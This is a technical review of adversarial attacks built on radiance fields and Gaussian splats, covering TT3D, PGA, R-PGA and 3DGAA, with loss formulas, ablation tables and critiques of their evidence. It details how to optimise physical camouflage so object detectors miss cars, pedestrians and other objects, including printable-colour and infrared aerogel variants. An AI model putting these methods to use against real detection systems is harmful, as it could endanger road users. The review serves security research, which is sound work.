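The weights can act as a prior, a built-in preference for textures that the optimisation reaches sooner, but they don't rule out other textures. Instant-NGP, for example, keeps grids at several resolutions, and the finest can hold quite detailed patterns if the optimisation runs for long enough.

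If the radiance field helps, it's more likely because its parameters are tied together than because there are fewer of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of mesh attacks to the "high-dimensional mesh space", but a radiance field can have far more parameters than a mesh. Nguyen, Ergezer and Green (2024), in *AdvIRL*, counted 13 million in the Instant-NGP models they attacked. TT3D's grid may be smaller, and TT3D leaves the density half alone, but a mesh with ten thousand vertices has only 30,000 colour values.

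The idea of changing a network's weights instead of an image's pixels is older than NeRF. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, trained a network from random weights to reproduce a single photograph while also fooling a classifier. The network had seen no other images, so any preference for natural-looking texture had to come from its architecture. The classifier VGG-19 still misclassified these pictures 97% of the time after a random rotation of up to a tenth of a degree, and 45% of the time after up to half a degree. For an attack that changed the pixels directly, the rates were 53% and 7%. Half of the human judgements found the two attacks' changes equally visible, and the rest more often found the network's changes more visible.

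That is evidence of robustness to small movements, but not of transfer to another model. Gittings and colleagues tested transfer only for stickers, and their stickers transferred about as well as an earlier method's once they covered more than a quarter of the image.

### Which weights matter

Huang and colleagues ran the attack on 100 objects from 30 categories, with a random target label for each, and rendered every finished object from 100 random viewpoints. They then repeated the attack, changing only the network or only the grid. The table gives the share of renders that received the target label when ResNet-101 was the surrogate. The last column is the average over the ten classifiers that the attack did not use, including ResNet-50.

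| Weights optimised | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | Average of ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network only | 56.9% | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| Appearance grid only | 80.9% | 64.9% | 52.9% |
| Both | 89.0% | 78.9% | 65.4% |

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the averages over ten victims were 19.4%, 31.9% and 51.1%, in the same order. These results are solid evidence for optimising both sets of weights, at least for these objects and classifiers.

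Huang and colleagues suggest that the grid captures spatial relationships and that the network adds "decision-making" at a higher level, but they did not test this. Changing only the network works badly for a simpler reason. The network translates features into colours, so two places on the object with the same features always get the same colour. Changing the grid can give those places different features, and therefore different colours.

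The same numbers fit poorly with the simplest version of the overfitting argument, that more sharing means less overfitting. If that were true, the colour network should keep the largest share of its success when the classifier changes, because each of its weights can affect the whole surface. Instead it kept the smallest share, averaging 58% of its ResNet-101 success on the ten victims, compared with 65% for the grid and 73% for both together. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the shares were 33%, 36% and 53%. Perhaps the network alone is so weak that its objects barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary, by too small a margin to fool another model. A comparison at equal success on the surrogate would settle that, but the experiment didn't include one.

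The mesh baseline, which adjusts vertex colours and positions, provides the most direct evidence of overfitting, because it succeeds on 99.9% of renders with ResNet-101 but only 4.9% with ResNet-50. However, Huang and colleagues put no limit on the baseline's colour changes, so it differs from TT3D in its penalties as well as its parameterisation. To isolate the effect of shared weights, they would need to run the vertex-colour attack with TT3D's image penalty, and ideally also with the colours smoothed over neighbouring vertices. If the smoothed version transferred as well as TT3D, the radiance field would be only one of several ways to get a smooth texture.

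Moving the vertices adds less. It raised TT3D's success rate on ResNet-50 from 77.0% to 78.9%. The average over all ten victims rose from 61.1% to 65.4%, but much of that gain came from DenseNet-121, which went from 73.0% to 89.1%. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the average rose from 44.7% to 51.1%. Success on ResNet-101 itself fell from 91.6% to 89.0% when the vertices could move. Changing the shape alone, with the penalties in place, hardly ever produced the target label.

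Huang and colleagues do not state whether vertices could also move in the runs that optimised only the network or only the grid. This omission matters little for ResNet-50, because optimising both with fixed vertices still beats optimising the grid alone by 12 points.

### Naturalness against success

The weight $\beta$ multiplies all four penalties, so raising it pulls both colour and shape back towards the original. Huang and colleagues tried three values with ResNet-101 as the surrogate. They measured the change with PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and LPIPS, a distance computed by a neural network that roughly follows human judgement. More similar images have a higher PSNR and a lower LPIPS. The pixel errors in the table are converted from PSNR and given as a share of the full brightness range.

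| $\beta$ | PSNR | Typical pixel error | LPIPS | Success across the eleven classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.5 | 7.5% | 0.145 | mostly above 80% |
| 1,000 | 28.0 | 4.0% | 0.115 | 52% to 89% |
| 10,000 | 33.3 | 2.2% | 0.087 | above 30% on all |
| No attack | 39.0 | 1.1% | 0.029 | |

The last row shows the reconstruction before the attack, which already differs slightly from the original images. Huang and colleagues chose 1,000 and used it for all their other results.

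Even at 10,000, LPIPS is three times as high as for the clean reconstruction. The pixel errors may also make the changes look smaller than they are, because the unchanging white background would lower the average. Huang and colleagues say that the object carries meaningful textures instead of noise at every setting, and their example of bread optimised to be labelled a stove does look more orderly than the mesh baseline's speckle. But they base this claim on similarity scores and pictures, and did not ask people whether the objects looked natural.

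### Later attacks on learned representations

Nguyen and colleagues also change the parameters of Instant-NGP, but they render the images with the radiance field itself and do not use gradients. A reinforcement learning program proposes changes to the parameters, renders the object and receives a reward based on the labels from the image classifier CLIP. CLIP labelled a truck a cannon in 15 of 20 renders and a horse a triceratops in 8 of 20. Targeted attacks took two days on average. They attribute this partly to the search covering 13 million parameters, and propose searching only the ones that matter most. The objects exist only as files, and there are too few of them to compare this search with any other.

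Other researchers have returned to changing the input of a fixed network, as *Adv3D* did, but with networks trained on far more data. The weights in TT3D are learned from photographs of one object, whereas a large generative model also contains information about what other objects look like, which might keep the adversarial object looking more plausible.

The clearest results so far are for flat images. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) compress a picture with the encoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then optimise the compressed code and decode it. The decoder turns small changes in the code into mostly smooth changes in the picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four transformer-based classifiers on an average of 86.5% of images, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. Transformers process images quite differently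 from ResNet-50, so this is the kind of gain we would expect from the overfitting argument. On four other convolutional networks, which are built more like ResNet-50, the attack did slightly worse than the best earlier method. It also differs from competing methods in ways other than the search space. It smooths the code every ten steps, and it can exceed its limit on pixel changes because it enforces that limit only through a penalty. Shaar and colleagues also count any wrong label as a success, which is an easier aim than TT3D's.

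*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to 3D with Trellis, a model that generates objects from a text description. Trellis first produces a coarse shape, which the attack does not change, and then a code for each part of the surface, which a decoder turns into splats. The attack adjusts these codes while Trellis is generating them. At each stage it predicts roughly how the finished object will look, renders that prediction from random viewpoints with a splat renderer, and backpropagates the gradient to the codes.

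The success rate was 92.2%, compared with 45.1% without the prediction step. But ResNet-50 was both surrogate and victim, so this is a white-box result and does not measure transfer between classifiers. The success rate also covers only the 21.5% of generated objects that ResNet-50 recognised before any attack. When Hu and colleagues re-rendered the adversarial objects in the 3D program Blender, with different lighting and materials, the classifier's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%.

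## How is a vehicle camouflage made from Gaussian splats?

Each splat in a car model carries its own colour, so an attack can repaint the car directly rather than through a neural network. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation*, describe their method, PGA, as the first physical attack built on 3DGS. Unlike *Adv3D*, which hides the vehicles around a car, PGA aims to make a detector miss or mislabel the car itself from any side. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, extended the method to also change the light falling on the car.

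### From photographs to the detector

PGA starts from 200 to 300 images of the vehicle, taken from different distances and angles. A video is a convenient source of these images, according to Lou and colleagues' supplement. The researchers fit a splat scene of both the vehicle and its surroundings to the images, so they don't need a ready-made mesh. For their main experiments, however, they took the images in the CARLA simulator to compare PGA with mesh methods. Most of the scores therefore come from splat reconstructions of a simulated car.

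At each step, the renderer draws the scene from cameras placed around the vehicle. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects in images, supplies a mask $M$ of the area to camouflage. PGA takes this area from a render with the altered splats, pastes it onto a render with the original ones, and passes the result, $I_{det}$, to the detector.

*Adv3D* pastes its car with the same formula, but onto a photograph from another source. In PGA both images show the same scene, so the car keeps its shadow and matches the light around it. The mask also stops soft-edged splats near the car's outline from tinting the road behind them. In the main experiments the mask covers only part of the bodywork, which leaves less room for a pattern but would make the pattern easier to apply to a real car.

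The detection loss is

$$L_{det}=\sum_{I}\text{Conf}_{m^*}^{(I)},\qquad m^*=\arg\max_m \text{IoU}\big(gt^{(I)},\,b_m^{(I)}\big).$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For each image $I$, the loss selects the predicted box $b_m$ that has the highest IoU with the vehicle's true box $gt$, and takes the detector's confidence that this box contains a car. Unlike the loss in *Adv3D*, which covers every box in the image, PGA's loss requires the vehicle's location, which is available when the attacker has built the scene.

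### Why splats can show a different colour to each camera

A point on a matt painted door has one colour, but a splat scene can give it several because of what Lou and colleagues call mutual occlusion and self-occlusion.

The positions of the splats cause mutual occlusion. Ordinary 3DGS training only requires the renders to match the photographs, so it can leave semi-transparent splats floating above the real surface. Suppose an opaque splat of brightness $b$ lies on the door, and another splat of brightness $a$ and opacity 0.6 floats 5 centimetres in front of it. A camera facing the door records $0.6a+0.4b$ because its line of sight passes through the floating splat. At 45 degrees, the line of sight to the same point passes beside the floating splat, so the camera records $b$.

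| Splats at this point | Camera facing the door | Camera at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, $a=b=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the attack, $a=1$ and $b=0$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| One opaque splat on the surface, brightness $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |

The reconstruction looks correct before the attack because both splats have the same brightness. The optimisation can then give them different values, making the door fairly light (0.6) from the front and black (0) from the side. This difference may be what lowers the detector's confidence in both views, but no paint can reproduce it. A printed pattern would need a single brightness, and a compromise of 0.3 would be wrong by 0.3 in each view.

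With a single opaque splat on the surface, as in the last row, both lines of sight end at the same colour. PGA moves the scene towards this state with penalties from SuGaR, a method that Guédon and Lepetit published in 2024 for extracting meshes from splats. SuGaR's main penalty compares two estimates of how far a point $p$ is from the surface:

$$R=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big|\hat f(p)-f(p)\big|,\qquad |f(p)|=s\sqrt{-2\ln d(p)}.$$

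The estimate $\hat f$ comes from a rendered depth map, which records the distance to the visible surface at each pixel. The estimate $f$ comes from the density $d(p)$ of the splats at that point and the thickness $s$ of the nearest splat, assuming the splats are flat and opaque. The density at the centre of the floating splat is 0.6, so if the splat is 5 millimetres thick, $f$ puts the surface about 5 millimetres away. A depth map that blends the two splats' depths in the same proportions as their colours would put it 2 centimetres away. Training can reduce this disagreement by fading the splat out or moving it onto the door.

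Opaque splats also keep the far side of the car from showing through. Two layers with an opacity of 0.7 each let through 9% of what lies behind them, enough for the optimisation to use colours on the opposite door.

Self-occlusion can occur even with one splat in the right place. 3DGS lets a splat's colour vary with the viewing direction $v$ so that it can reproduce reflections. It builds the colour from spherical harmonics, a fixed set of patterns over all directions, and stores a coefficient $k$ for each pattern:

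$$c(v)=\tfrac12+Y_0\,k_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{3}\sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell}Y_{\ell m}(v)\,k_{\ell m}.$$

The zero-order pattern $Y_0$ is the same in every direction, and the higher orders add increasingly fine variation. Each splat usually has 16 coefficients for each of red, green and blue, or 48 in total. If the higher orders add 0.4 on the left and subtract 0.4 on the right, a splat with a base brightness of 0.5 appears as 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right, like a small ball painted differently on each side.

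PGA therefore changes only $k_0$, which is three numbers per splat, and keeps the reconstructed positions, shapes, opacities and higher-order coefficients. Because $Y_0$ is about 0.28 in every direction, raising $k_0$ by 0.1 brightens the splat by 0.028 in all views. In the supplement's example pictures, camouflage made without these measures changes visibly as the camera moves.

### Letting the background resist the attack

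A camouflage can work in the training images for reasons that have little to do with the car. Perhaps the detector was already unsure because of a particular wall behind it, and the pattern exploits that. PGA tries to remove such fragile effects by changing the background in the detector's favour while it optimises the car:

$$\min_{k_0}\ \max_{\sigma}\ L_{det}\big(I_{det}+\sigma\cdot(1-M)\big),$$

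where $\sigma$ is a small change to the background pixels. For each view, the method first takes ten steps that adjust $\sigma$ to raise the loss, which makes the detector more confident that it sees a car. It then takes twenty steps that adjust the splats to lower the loss against this harder background.

Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 0.1 on the original background, but a small change behind the car raises it back to 0.7. A second pattern lowers it only to 0.3 on the original background, but the confidence rises only to 0.35 on the worst one. Ordinary optimisation selects the first pattern because 0.1 is lower than 0.3, while the min-max version selects the second because 0.35 is lower than 0.7.

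The permitted change is very small. Lou and colleagues set its limit $\epsilon$ to 0.001 to keep the task from becoming too hard. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the usual way, that is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, and saving the picture could round it away. It may still affect the optimisation because it acts on a great many pixels. For a limit on each pixel value separately, a first-order approximation gives

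$$\max_{|\sigma_i|\le\epsilon} L_{det}(\sigma)\ \approx\ L_{det}(0)+\epsilon\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{background}}\left|\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is a background pixel value. The sum measures how strongly the detector's confidence depends on the background, and a 640 by 640 colour image contains over a million such values. The min-max step is thus close to a penalty on that dependence. It does not show the camouflage a different street, so its benefit in new surroundings needs a test of its own.

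### The complete loss

PGA also applies expectation over transformation, with random scale, contrast, brightness and noise, and adds three penalties on colour. With $T$ for the random transformations, the full loss is

$$L_{total}=L_{det}\big(T(I_{det}+\sigma\cdot(1-M))\big)+\lambda\big(\text{NPS}+L_{clr}+\lVert k_0-k_0^{ori}\rVert_2\big).$$

NPS, the non-printability score, is small when the colours lie close to ones a printer can produce. The last term keeps the splats' colours near their original values $k_0^{ori}$. The middle term is meant to make the car less conspicuous. An algorithm groups the background colours into clusters and keeps the most common ones, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, as a palette. The penalty is the average distance from each camouflaged pixel to the nearest palette colour:

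$$L_{clr}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Omega}\min_i\lVert I_{det}(x,y)-c_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pixels inside the mask. Each optimisation step then moves $k_0$ against the gradient of the total loss. (The paper prints a plus sign in this update, which would raise the loss, and TRLou's code page for *PGA* now refers readers to the code for R-PGA.)

With the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, PGA lowered the score of Faster R-CNN, the surrogate detector, to between 2.5% and 5.8%. At 1, the score was 88%, close to that of an unpainted car. The default, 0.1, is therefore the strongest tested penalty at which the attack still worked. The results give little evidence of how well a truly inconspicuous pattern would do.

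### What each part of PGA contributes

The scores are AP@0.5, the average precision for cars when a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Lou and colleagues optimised the camouflage on Faster R-CNN and also tested it on three other detectors. The last column gives the range of scores across versions that lacked either the measures against occlusion or the min-max step.

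| Detector | Complete PGA | One technique missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 3.6% | 8.1% to 10.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 47.2% | 50.4% to 54.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 11.9% | 16.3% to 20.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 28.8% | 34.5% to 36.8% |
| Average | 22.9% | 27.3% to 30.5% |

An unpainted car averaged about 86% in the same test, so most of the drop remains when one technique is missing. Each technique adds 4 to 8 points to the drop on average. Expectation over transformation made a smaller difference, lowering Faster R-CNN's score from 5.5% to 3.6%.

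These runs may not reliably show how much each technique contributes. For PGA's default settings, the supplement reports different scores of 2.5% on Faster R-CNN, 52.6% on YOLOv5 and 18.1% on Mask R-CNN. The last two are 5 to 6 points higher than in the table, a gap about as large as the effect of removing a technique. The supplement may have used different test images. In its experiment on the optimiser's learning rate, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 worsened the Faster R-CNN score from 9.9% to 12.8%, but raising it again to 0.001 improved the score to 5.6%, which also suggests some randomness. Lou and colleagues do not report repeated runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

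The limit on the background change made little difference over a hundredfold range:

| Limit $\epsilon$ | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.0% | 54.2% | 22.9% |
| 0.0005 | 2.5% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| 0.001 (default) | 2.5% | 52.6% | 18.1% |
| 0.005 | 3.6% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% | 54.2% | 18.7% |

The smallest limit, a tenth of the default, noticeably weakened the attack only on Mask R-CNN. That is a little surprising if resistance from the background matters as much as the ablation suggests. A useful control would replace the optimised background changes with random ones and keep the same schedule of optimisation steps.

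AP inside a simulator is only a partial test of the measures against occlusion, whose main purpose is to produce a pattern that one coat of colour can reproduce. The researchers could test this directly by fixing the colours on a surface, rendering it again from all sides and comparing the result with the original splat renders.

### Pedestrians, hydrants and infrared cameras

Lou and colleagues also placed a person, a fire hydrant and a bench in CARLA, took about 200 images and ran the attack on each.

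| Object | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person, attacked | 12.7% | 81.0% | 19.6% |
| Fire hydrant, original | 67.1% | 93.7% | 85.4% |
| Fire hydrant, attacked | 0% | 57.0% | 5.7% |
| Bench, original | 68.3% | 75.9% | 72.1% |
| Bench, attacked | 0% | 24.1% | 5.2% |

The attack works on objects other than cars, but it transfers unevenly between detectors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, so a pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN transfers to it easily. YOLOv5 has a different design and still found the person in most images. The experiment also has no control object with an ordinary bright pattern, and an odd colour alone might lower the scores for a hydrant or a bench.

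For the infrared version, the researchers reconstructed the scene from drone footage of a real vehicle, filmed with an infrared camera. Warm surfaces look bright in such footage, so a splat's colour represents apparent temperature. The researchers let the attack only darken splats, because patches of aerogel, an insulating material, can make parts of a car look cooler. The supplement shows example pictures in which the attack works but gives no detection scores. It also provides only pictures for a version meant to make the detector label the car as a person, a truck or broccoli.

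### Separating paint from light

In R-PGA, Lou and colleagues name three weaknesses of earlier camouflage methods. The simulators they use, such as CARLA, differ from real streets. Most methods ignore lighting and surface materials or model them too simply. Optimising the average result can also leave some views in which the camouflage consistently fails.

The complaint about lighting applies to some earlier work more than to others. RAUCA had already included light and weather in a mesh render, and *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several of the same researchers, also simulated changes in illumination. The complaint does apply to PGA, which keeps the light that fell on the car when the camera recorded it.

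Suppose a grey car reflects half of the light that reaches it. If its sunny side receives 1.6 units of light and its shaded side 0.4, they have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. Ordinary 3DGS stores these brightnesses as the colours of the splats, so the colours include the effect of the lighting. An attack that edits the stored colours could raise the shaded side to 0.6. To be that bright in the same light, real paint would have to reflect 1.5 times the light it receives, which is impossible.

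R-PGA gives each splat an albedo $a$ instead, the fraction of red, green and blue light that the surface reflects. The albedo cannot exceed 1, so the shaded side in this example cannot become brighter than 0.4. Each splat also has a surface direction $n$, a roughness and a value for how metallic it is. The renderer computes the light leaving a point $x$ towards the camera with the rendering equation:

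$$L_o(\omega_o,x)=\int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o,x)\,L_i(\omega_i,x)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i.$$

The integral adds up the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The factor $\omega_i\cdot n$ reduces the contribution of light that arrives at a shallow angle, and $f_r$ gives the share that the material sends towards the camera in direction $\omega_o$. For a perfectly matt surface, $f_r$ is $a/\pi$, so the result is the albedo $a$ multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the light. The direct light comes from an environment map, an image that records how much light arrives from each direction. Light that has bounced off other surfaces is approximated separately.

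The attack changes only the albedo, by $a\leftarrow a-\eta\nabla_a\mathcal J$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal J$ the attack's objective. It can therefore no longer lower $\mathcal J$ by painting a highlight or a shadow onto the car. PGA changed only $k_0$, which removed differences between views, but $k_0$ still mixed the paint's color with the average light on it.

Splitting brightness into paint and light is still a guess. A brightness of 0.2 could come from an albedo of 0.5 under 0.4 units of light or from an albedo of 0.25 under 0.8. Photographs from many sides narrow the possibilities because the whole car has to fit one environment map, but they don't remove the ambiguity. When the researchers tried to split the whole scene, the reconstruction collapsed because few cameras covered its edges and errors in shape, material and light made one another worse, so they reconstruct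 only the car this way. The paper doesn't compare the recovered albedo with the true paint colour, which is available in CARLA.

### Changing the light and the weather

To simulate new lighting, R-PGA replaces the environment map and renders the camouflage again. The background needs to change too, since a car in evening light would look wrong on a street at noon. An image translation network generates a matching background from the original photograph, the newly lit car and the new environment map. The detector is then run on an image of the car against this background.

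They trained the translation network on 21,600 pairs of images from the CARLA simulator, showing 18 vehicle models at dusk, at night, in harsh sun, in ordinary sun and under cloud. Their solution to the shortcomings of simulators therefore depends partly on a simulator. Although the network is meant to prepare the camouflage for real streets, it has learned how CARLA's streets look in different light. This may give R-PGA an advantage in its main experiments, which use test images from CARLA.

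The formula for the car has a further weakness. It takes the camouflaged area from the new render and the rest of the car from the original photograph:

$$I_{fg}=\mathcal R(G_{obj},c)\odot M_{tar}+I_{gt}^{obj}\odot(M_{obj}-M_{tar}).$$

Here $\mathcal R(G_{obj},c)$ is the render of the car's splats under the configuration $c$, and $M_{tar}$ and $M_{obj}$ are the masks of the camouflaged area and the whole car. As written, the formula would relight the doors but leave the windows and wheels in the old light, though the code may handle this differently.

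Fog is harder to simulate because it changes the light between the car and the camera, while the rendering equation describes only the light at the surface. The test set includes fog, but the background training data does not. R-PGA's results in fog therefore measure how well the pattern works in a condition that its simulator doesn't model.

### Sampling the difficult views more often

Lou and colleagues compared three earlier camouflage methods and found that detectors recognised the car from much the same angles with all three. They conclude that some views are inherently hard to attack, for instance because they mostly show parts of the car without camouflage. Expectation over transformation does not prioritise these views, and the gradients from easier views can outweigh theirs.

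R-PGA divides all combinations of distance, camera height, direction and lighting into a fixed set of configurations and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each. After rendering configuration $i$ and measuring its loss $L_i$, it updates the score and uses it to choose the next configurations:

$$s_i\leftarrow\mu s_i+(1-\mu)L_i,\qquad P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

All scores start at a high value, such as 10, so that the search tries every configuration early on. With $\mu=0.5$, the score of a configuration whose loss is 0.5 falls from 10 to 5.25 after one visit and to about 2.9 after two. The search is then far less likely to select that configuration than one it has never tried.

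The researchers justify this rule by showing that its expected gradient equals that of the function

$$\mathcal J_{LSE}=\tau\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{L_i/\tau},\qquad \max_i L_i\ \le\ \mathcal J_{LSE}\ \le\ \max_i L_i+\tau\ln N,$$

where $N$ is the number of configurations. Lowering $\mathcal J_{LSE}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, without a separate search for the worst view. The equality is exact only if the scores are the current losses. R-PGA uses running averages of past losses, so it holds approximately.

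The bound is also loose at the paper's setting of $\tau=1$. The loss for one view is a detector's confidence, which cannot exceed 1. For 4,320 configurations, the number of images in the test set for each method, $\ln N$ is 8.4, so the upper bound is more than eight times the largest possible loss. The rule samples harder configurations only moderately more often. If three configurations have scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, it samples them 50%, 27% and 22% of the time instead of a third each. With $\tau=0.1$, it would sample the hardest one more than 99% of the time.

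The function has a more modest interpretation that fits these numbers better. When the losses differ little compared with $\tau$,

$$\mathcal J_{LSE}\approx\tau\ln N+\text{mean}(L)+\frac{\text{variance}(L)}{2\tau}.$$

The attack then minimises the average loss plus a penalty for uneven loss across views. This addresses the researchers' criticism of methods that consider only the average, but it does not optimise the worst case.

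R-PGA's objective contains only the detection loss under this sampling rule. It omits PGA's changes to background pixels and three colour penalties, so it does not favour printable or inconspicuous colours.

### What each part of R-PGA contributes

The ablation removes one component at a time. Lou and colleagues optimised these camouflages on the detector YOLOv3 and tested them on five others. Of those five, PVT, a transformer-based detector, was the hardest to fool. The scores are AP@0.5, averaged over six kinds of weather and many viewpoints.

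| Version | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | PVT | Average of five victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete R-PGA | 2.3% | 25.2% | 7.7% |
| Without relightable splats | 8.2% | 34.5% | 13.5% |
| Without translated backgrounds | 6.8% | 29.0% | 11.5% |
| Without difficulty-based sampling | 6.5% | 28.8% | 10.3% |

Removing any component weakened the attack on all six detectors, which is better evidence than a change in the average alone. The relightable splats had the largest effect on average, which fits the argument about baked-in light. Translated backgrounds mattered most for Mask R-CNN, whose score rose from 5.7% to 15.5% without them. PGA averaged 18.2% on the same five victim models.

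## What is gained and lost when the attack may also reshape the splats?

PGA and R-PGA recolour a car without changing the shape of its splats. In *3DGAA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the attack change both colour and shape. They argue that attacks on texture alone tend to produce visible artefacts, and that changing the shape as well should make an attack stronger and more natural-looking.

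### Fourteen numbers per splat

3DGAA describes each splat with 14 numbers, and the attack may change all of them. Only some of these changes could be reproduced on a real car.

| Numbers | What they set | Could a maker copy a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Position (3) | Where the centre lies | Only if neighbouring splats move together, as in a dent or bulge |
| Scale (3) | Length along each axis | Only through the effect on the whole surface |
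| Rotation (4) | Direction of the axes | Only through the effect on the whole surface |
| Colour (3) | Red, green and blue | Yes, within the range of the paint or printer |
| Opacity (1) | Share of the light from behind that the splat blocks | Not on a solid part such as a door |

3DGAA stores rotation as a quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so only three of them can vary independently.

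Each splat has only three colour numbers, so it has the same colour from every direction, which rules out self-occlusion. But mutual occlusion by floating splats becomes easier, because the attack can now push splats off the surface and thin them out.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mode that changes only the ten geometric numbers and one that changes only the four appearance numbers. They recommend the appearance mode for painted or 3D-printed objects, but it includes opacity, which paint can't change. If a splat of brightness 0.5 and opacity 0.95 covers a dark interior of brightness 0.1, the camera records 0.48. Lowering the opacity to 0.2 gives 0.18. The attack has in effect cut a soft-edged hole in the door, and a camera in another position would see a different part of the interior through it.

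### From four images to an adversarial car

3DGAA gives four images of a vehicle to LGM, a network already trained to produce splats directly, whereas PGA fits splats to hundreds of images. 3DGAA's images come from the CARLA simulator and cover 20 vehicle models in five kinds of weather.

LGM's output contains stray splats and uneven patches, which a physical filtering module cleans up in two stages. The first stage estimates the density of splats around each splat and deletes those in the sparsest places. Its threshold is a percentile of the object's densities, so it deletes about the same share of splats from a clean reconstruction as from a messy one.

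The second stage smooths the object by enlarging each splat and making it fainter:

$$s'=\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \alpha'=\alpha\,\frac{s_1s_2s_3}{s'_1s'_2s'_3}.$$

Here $s$ stands for each of the three scales in turn, $\alpha$ is the opacity, and $\sigma$ grows with the distance to the nearest camera. With $\sigma$ at 5 millimetres, a flat splat measuring 10 by 10 by 2 millimetres grows to about 11.2 by 11.2 by 5.4, and its opacity falls from 0.9 to 0.27. About ten such splats, lined up in front of a camera, would be needed to block 95% of the light. This smoothing reduces jagged detail, but it works against PGA's penalties, which are meant to produce a thin, opaque layer on the surface.

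Zhang and colleagues report that the filter's two stages, smoothing and deletion, together remove 83.1% of artefacts. Smoothing alone removes 72.2% and deletion alone 19.8%. They are less clear about when the filter runs, since their overview puts it before the attack but they also describe it as a way to refine the optimised object. If it runs only before the attack, it can't remove stray splats that the attack itself creates.

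The attack then minimises

$$L=\lambda_{adv}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f_D(R(G,P))\big]+\frac{\lambda_{shape}}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert p_j-p_{j,0}\rVert^2+\lVert s_j-s_{j,0}\rVert^2+\lVert q_j\otimes q_{j,0}^{-1}\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term averages the detector's confidence $f_D$ in the car over renders $R(G,P)$ from different camera poses $P$. The second is meant to keep the position $p_j$, scale $s_j$ and rotation $q_j$ of each of the $N$ splats close to their original values. The weights change during the optimisation, but $\lambda_{shape}$ never falls below 0.4.

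As printed, the rotation part of the penalty has no effect. The product of two quaternions of length 1 also has length 1, so this part equals 1 however far the splat has turned. The code may compute it differently. Adding the whole shape penalty made little visible difference, changing LPIPS, the neural measure of image difference, from 0.5516 to 0.5503.

Before a render reaches the detector, an augmentation module adds noise that increases with distance, changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel, casts a soft shadow and covers a rectangle of the image. This applies expectation over transformation to the finished image. The brightness changes are modest compared with R-PGA's relighting, with a pixel value of 0.5 ending up between 0.40 and 0.60. The optimisation runs for 50 epochs and takes less than a minute on one GPU.

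### Digital results

Zhang and colleagues rendered the cars from 12 directions at distances of 3, 5 and 10 metres. The attack lowered mAP from 87.21% to 7.38%. It worked best from the side and at close range, and somewhat less well from the front or farther away.

They also report log confidence reduction (LCR), the logarithm of the detector's original confidence divided by its confidence under attack. If the logarithm is natural, the average LCR of 3.56 means that confidence falls from 0.90 to about 0.026. The next table gives the LCR of objects optimised on one detector and tested on six.

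| Optimised on | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.82 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 6.10 | 4.68 | 4.43 |
| Mask R-CNN | 2.84 | 2.42 | 2.23 | 6.18 | 4.85 | 4.42 |
| SSD | 1.05 | 0.77 | 2.35 | 5.20 | 3.62 | 3.21 |

Every object appears to work better on the three YOLO detectors than on the detector it was built to fool. That probably reflects how LCR is calculated more than how well the objects transfer. A fall in confidence from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the score, although neither value would normally produce a box, so an object can score very high on a detector that outputs very small confidences. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that SSD is the weakest surrogate for attacking the other five detectors. Mask R-CNN keeps about 47% of its confidence in objects optimised on SSD, but only 12% in those optimised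 on Faster R-CNN.

The objects also lowered the confidence of four segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. These models kept 41% to 53% of their confidence.

None of these tests includes a car whose splats were moved as far as the attack moves them, but in random directions. A car with a torn or blurred surface is harder to recognise even if nobody optimised the damage, so some of the drop may come from ordinary loss of image quality.

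### Shape works faster than colour

Zhang and colleagues optimised the splats' geometry and appearance parameters separately. Changing geometry produced a high LCR within 30 epochs, while changing appearance took up to 200 epochs but reached a comparable or higher LCR. When they optimised one type of parameter at a time, position and scale took effect fastest, followed by colour and opacity. Rotation was slowest and still had the lowest LCR after 400 epochs.

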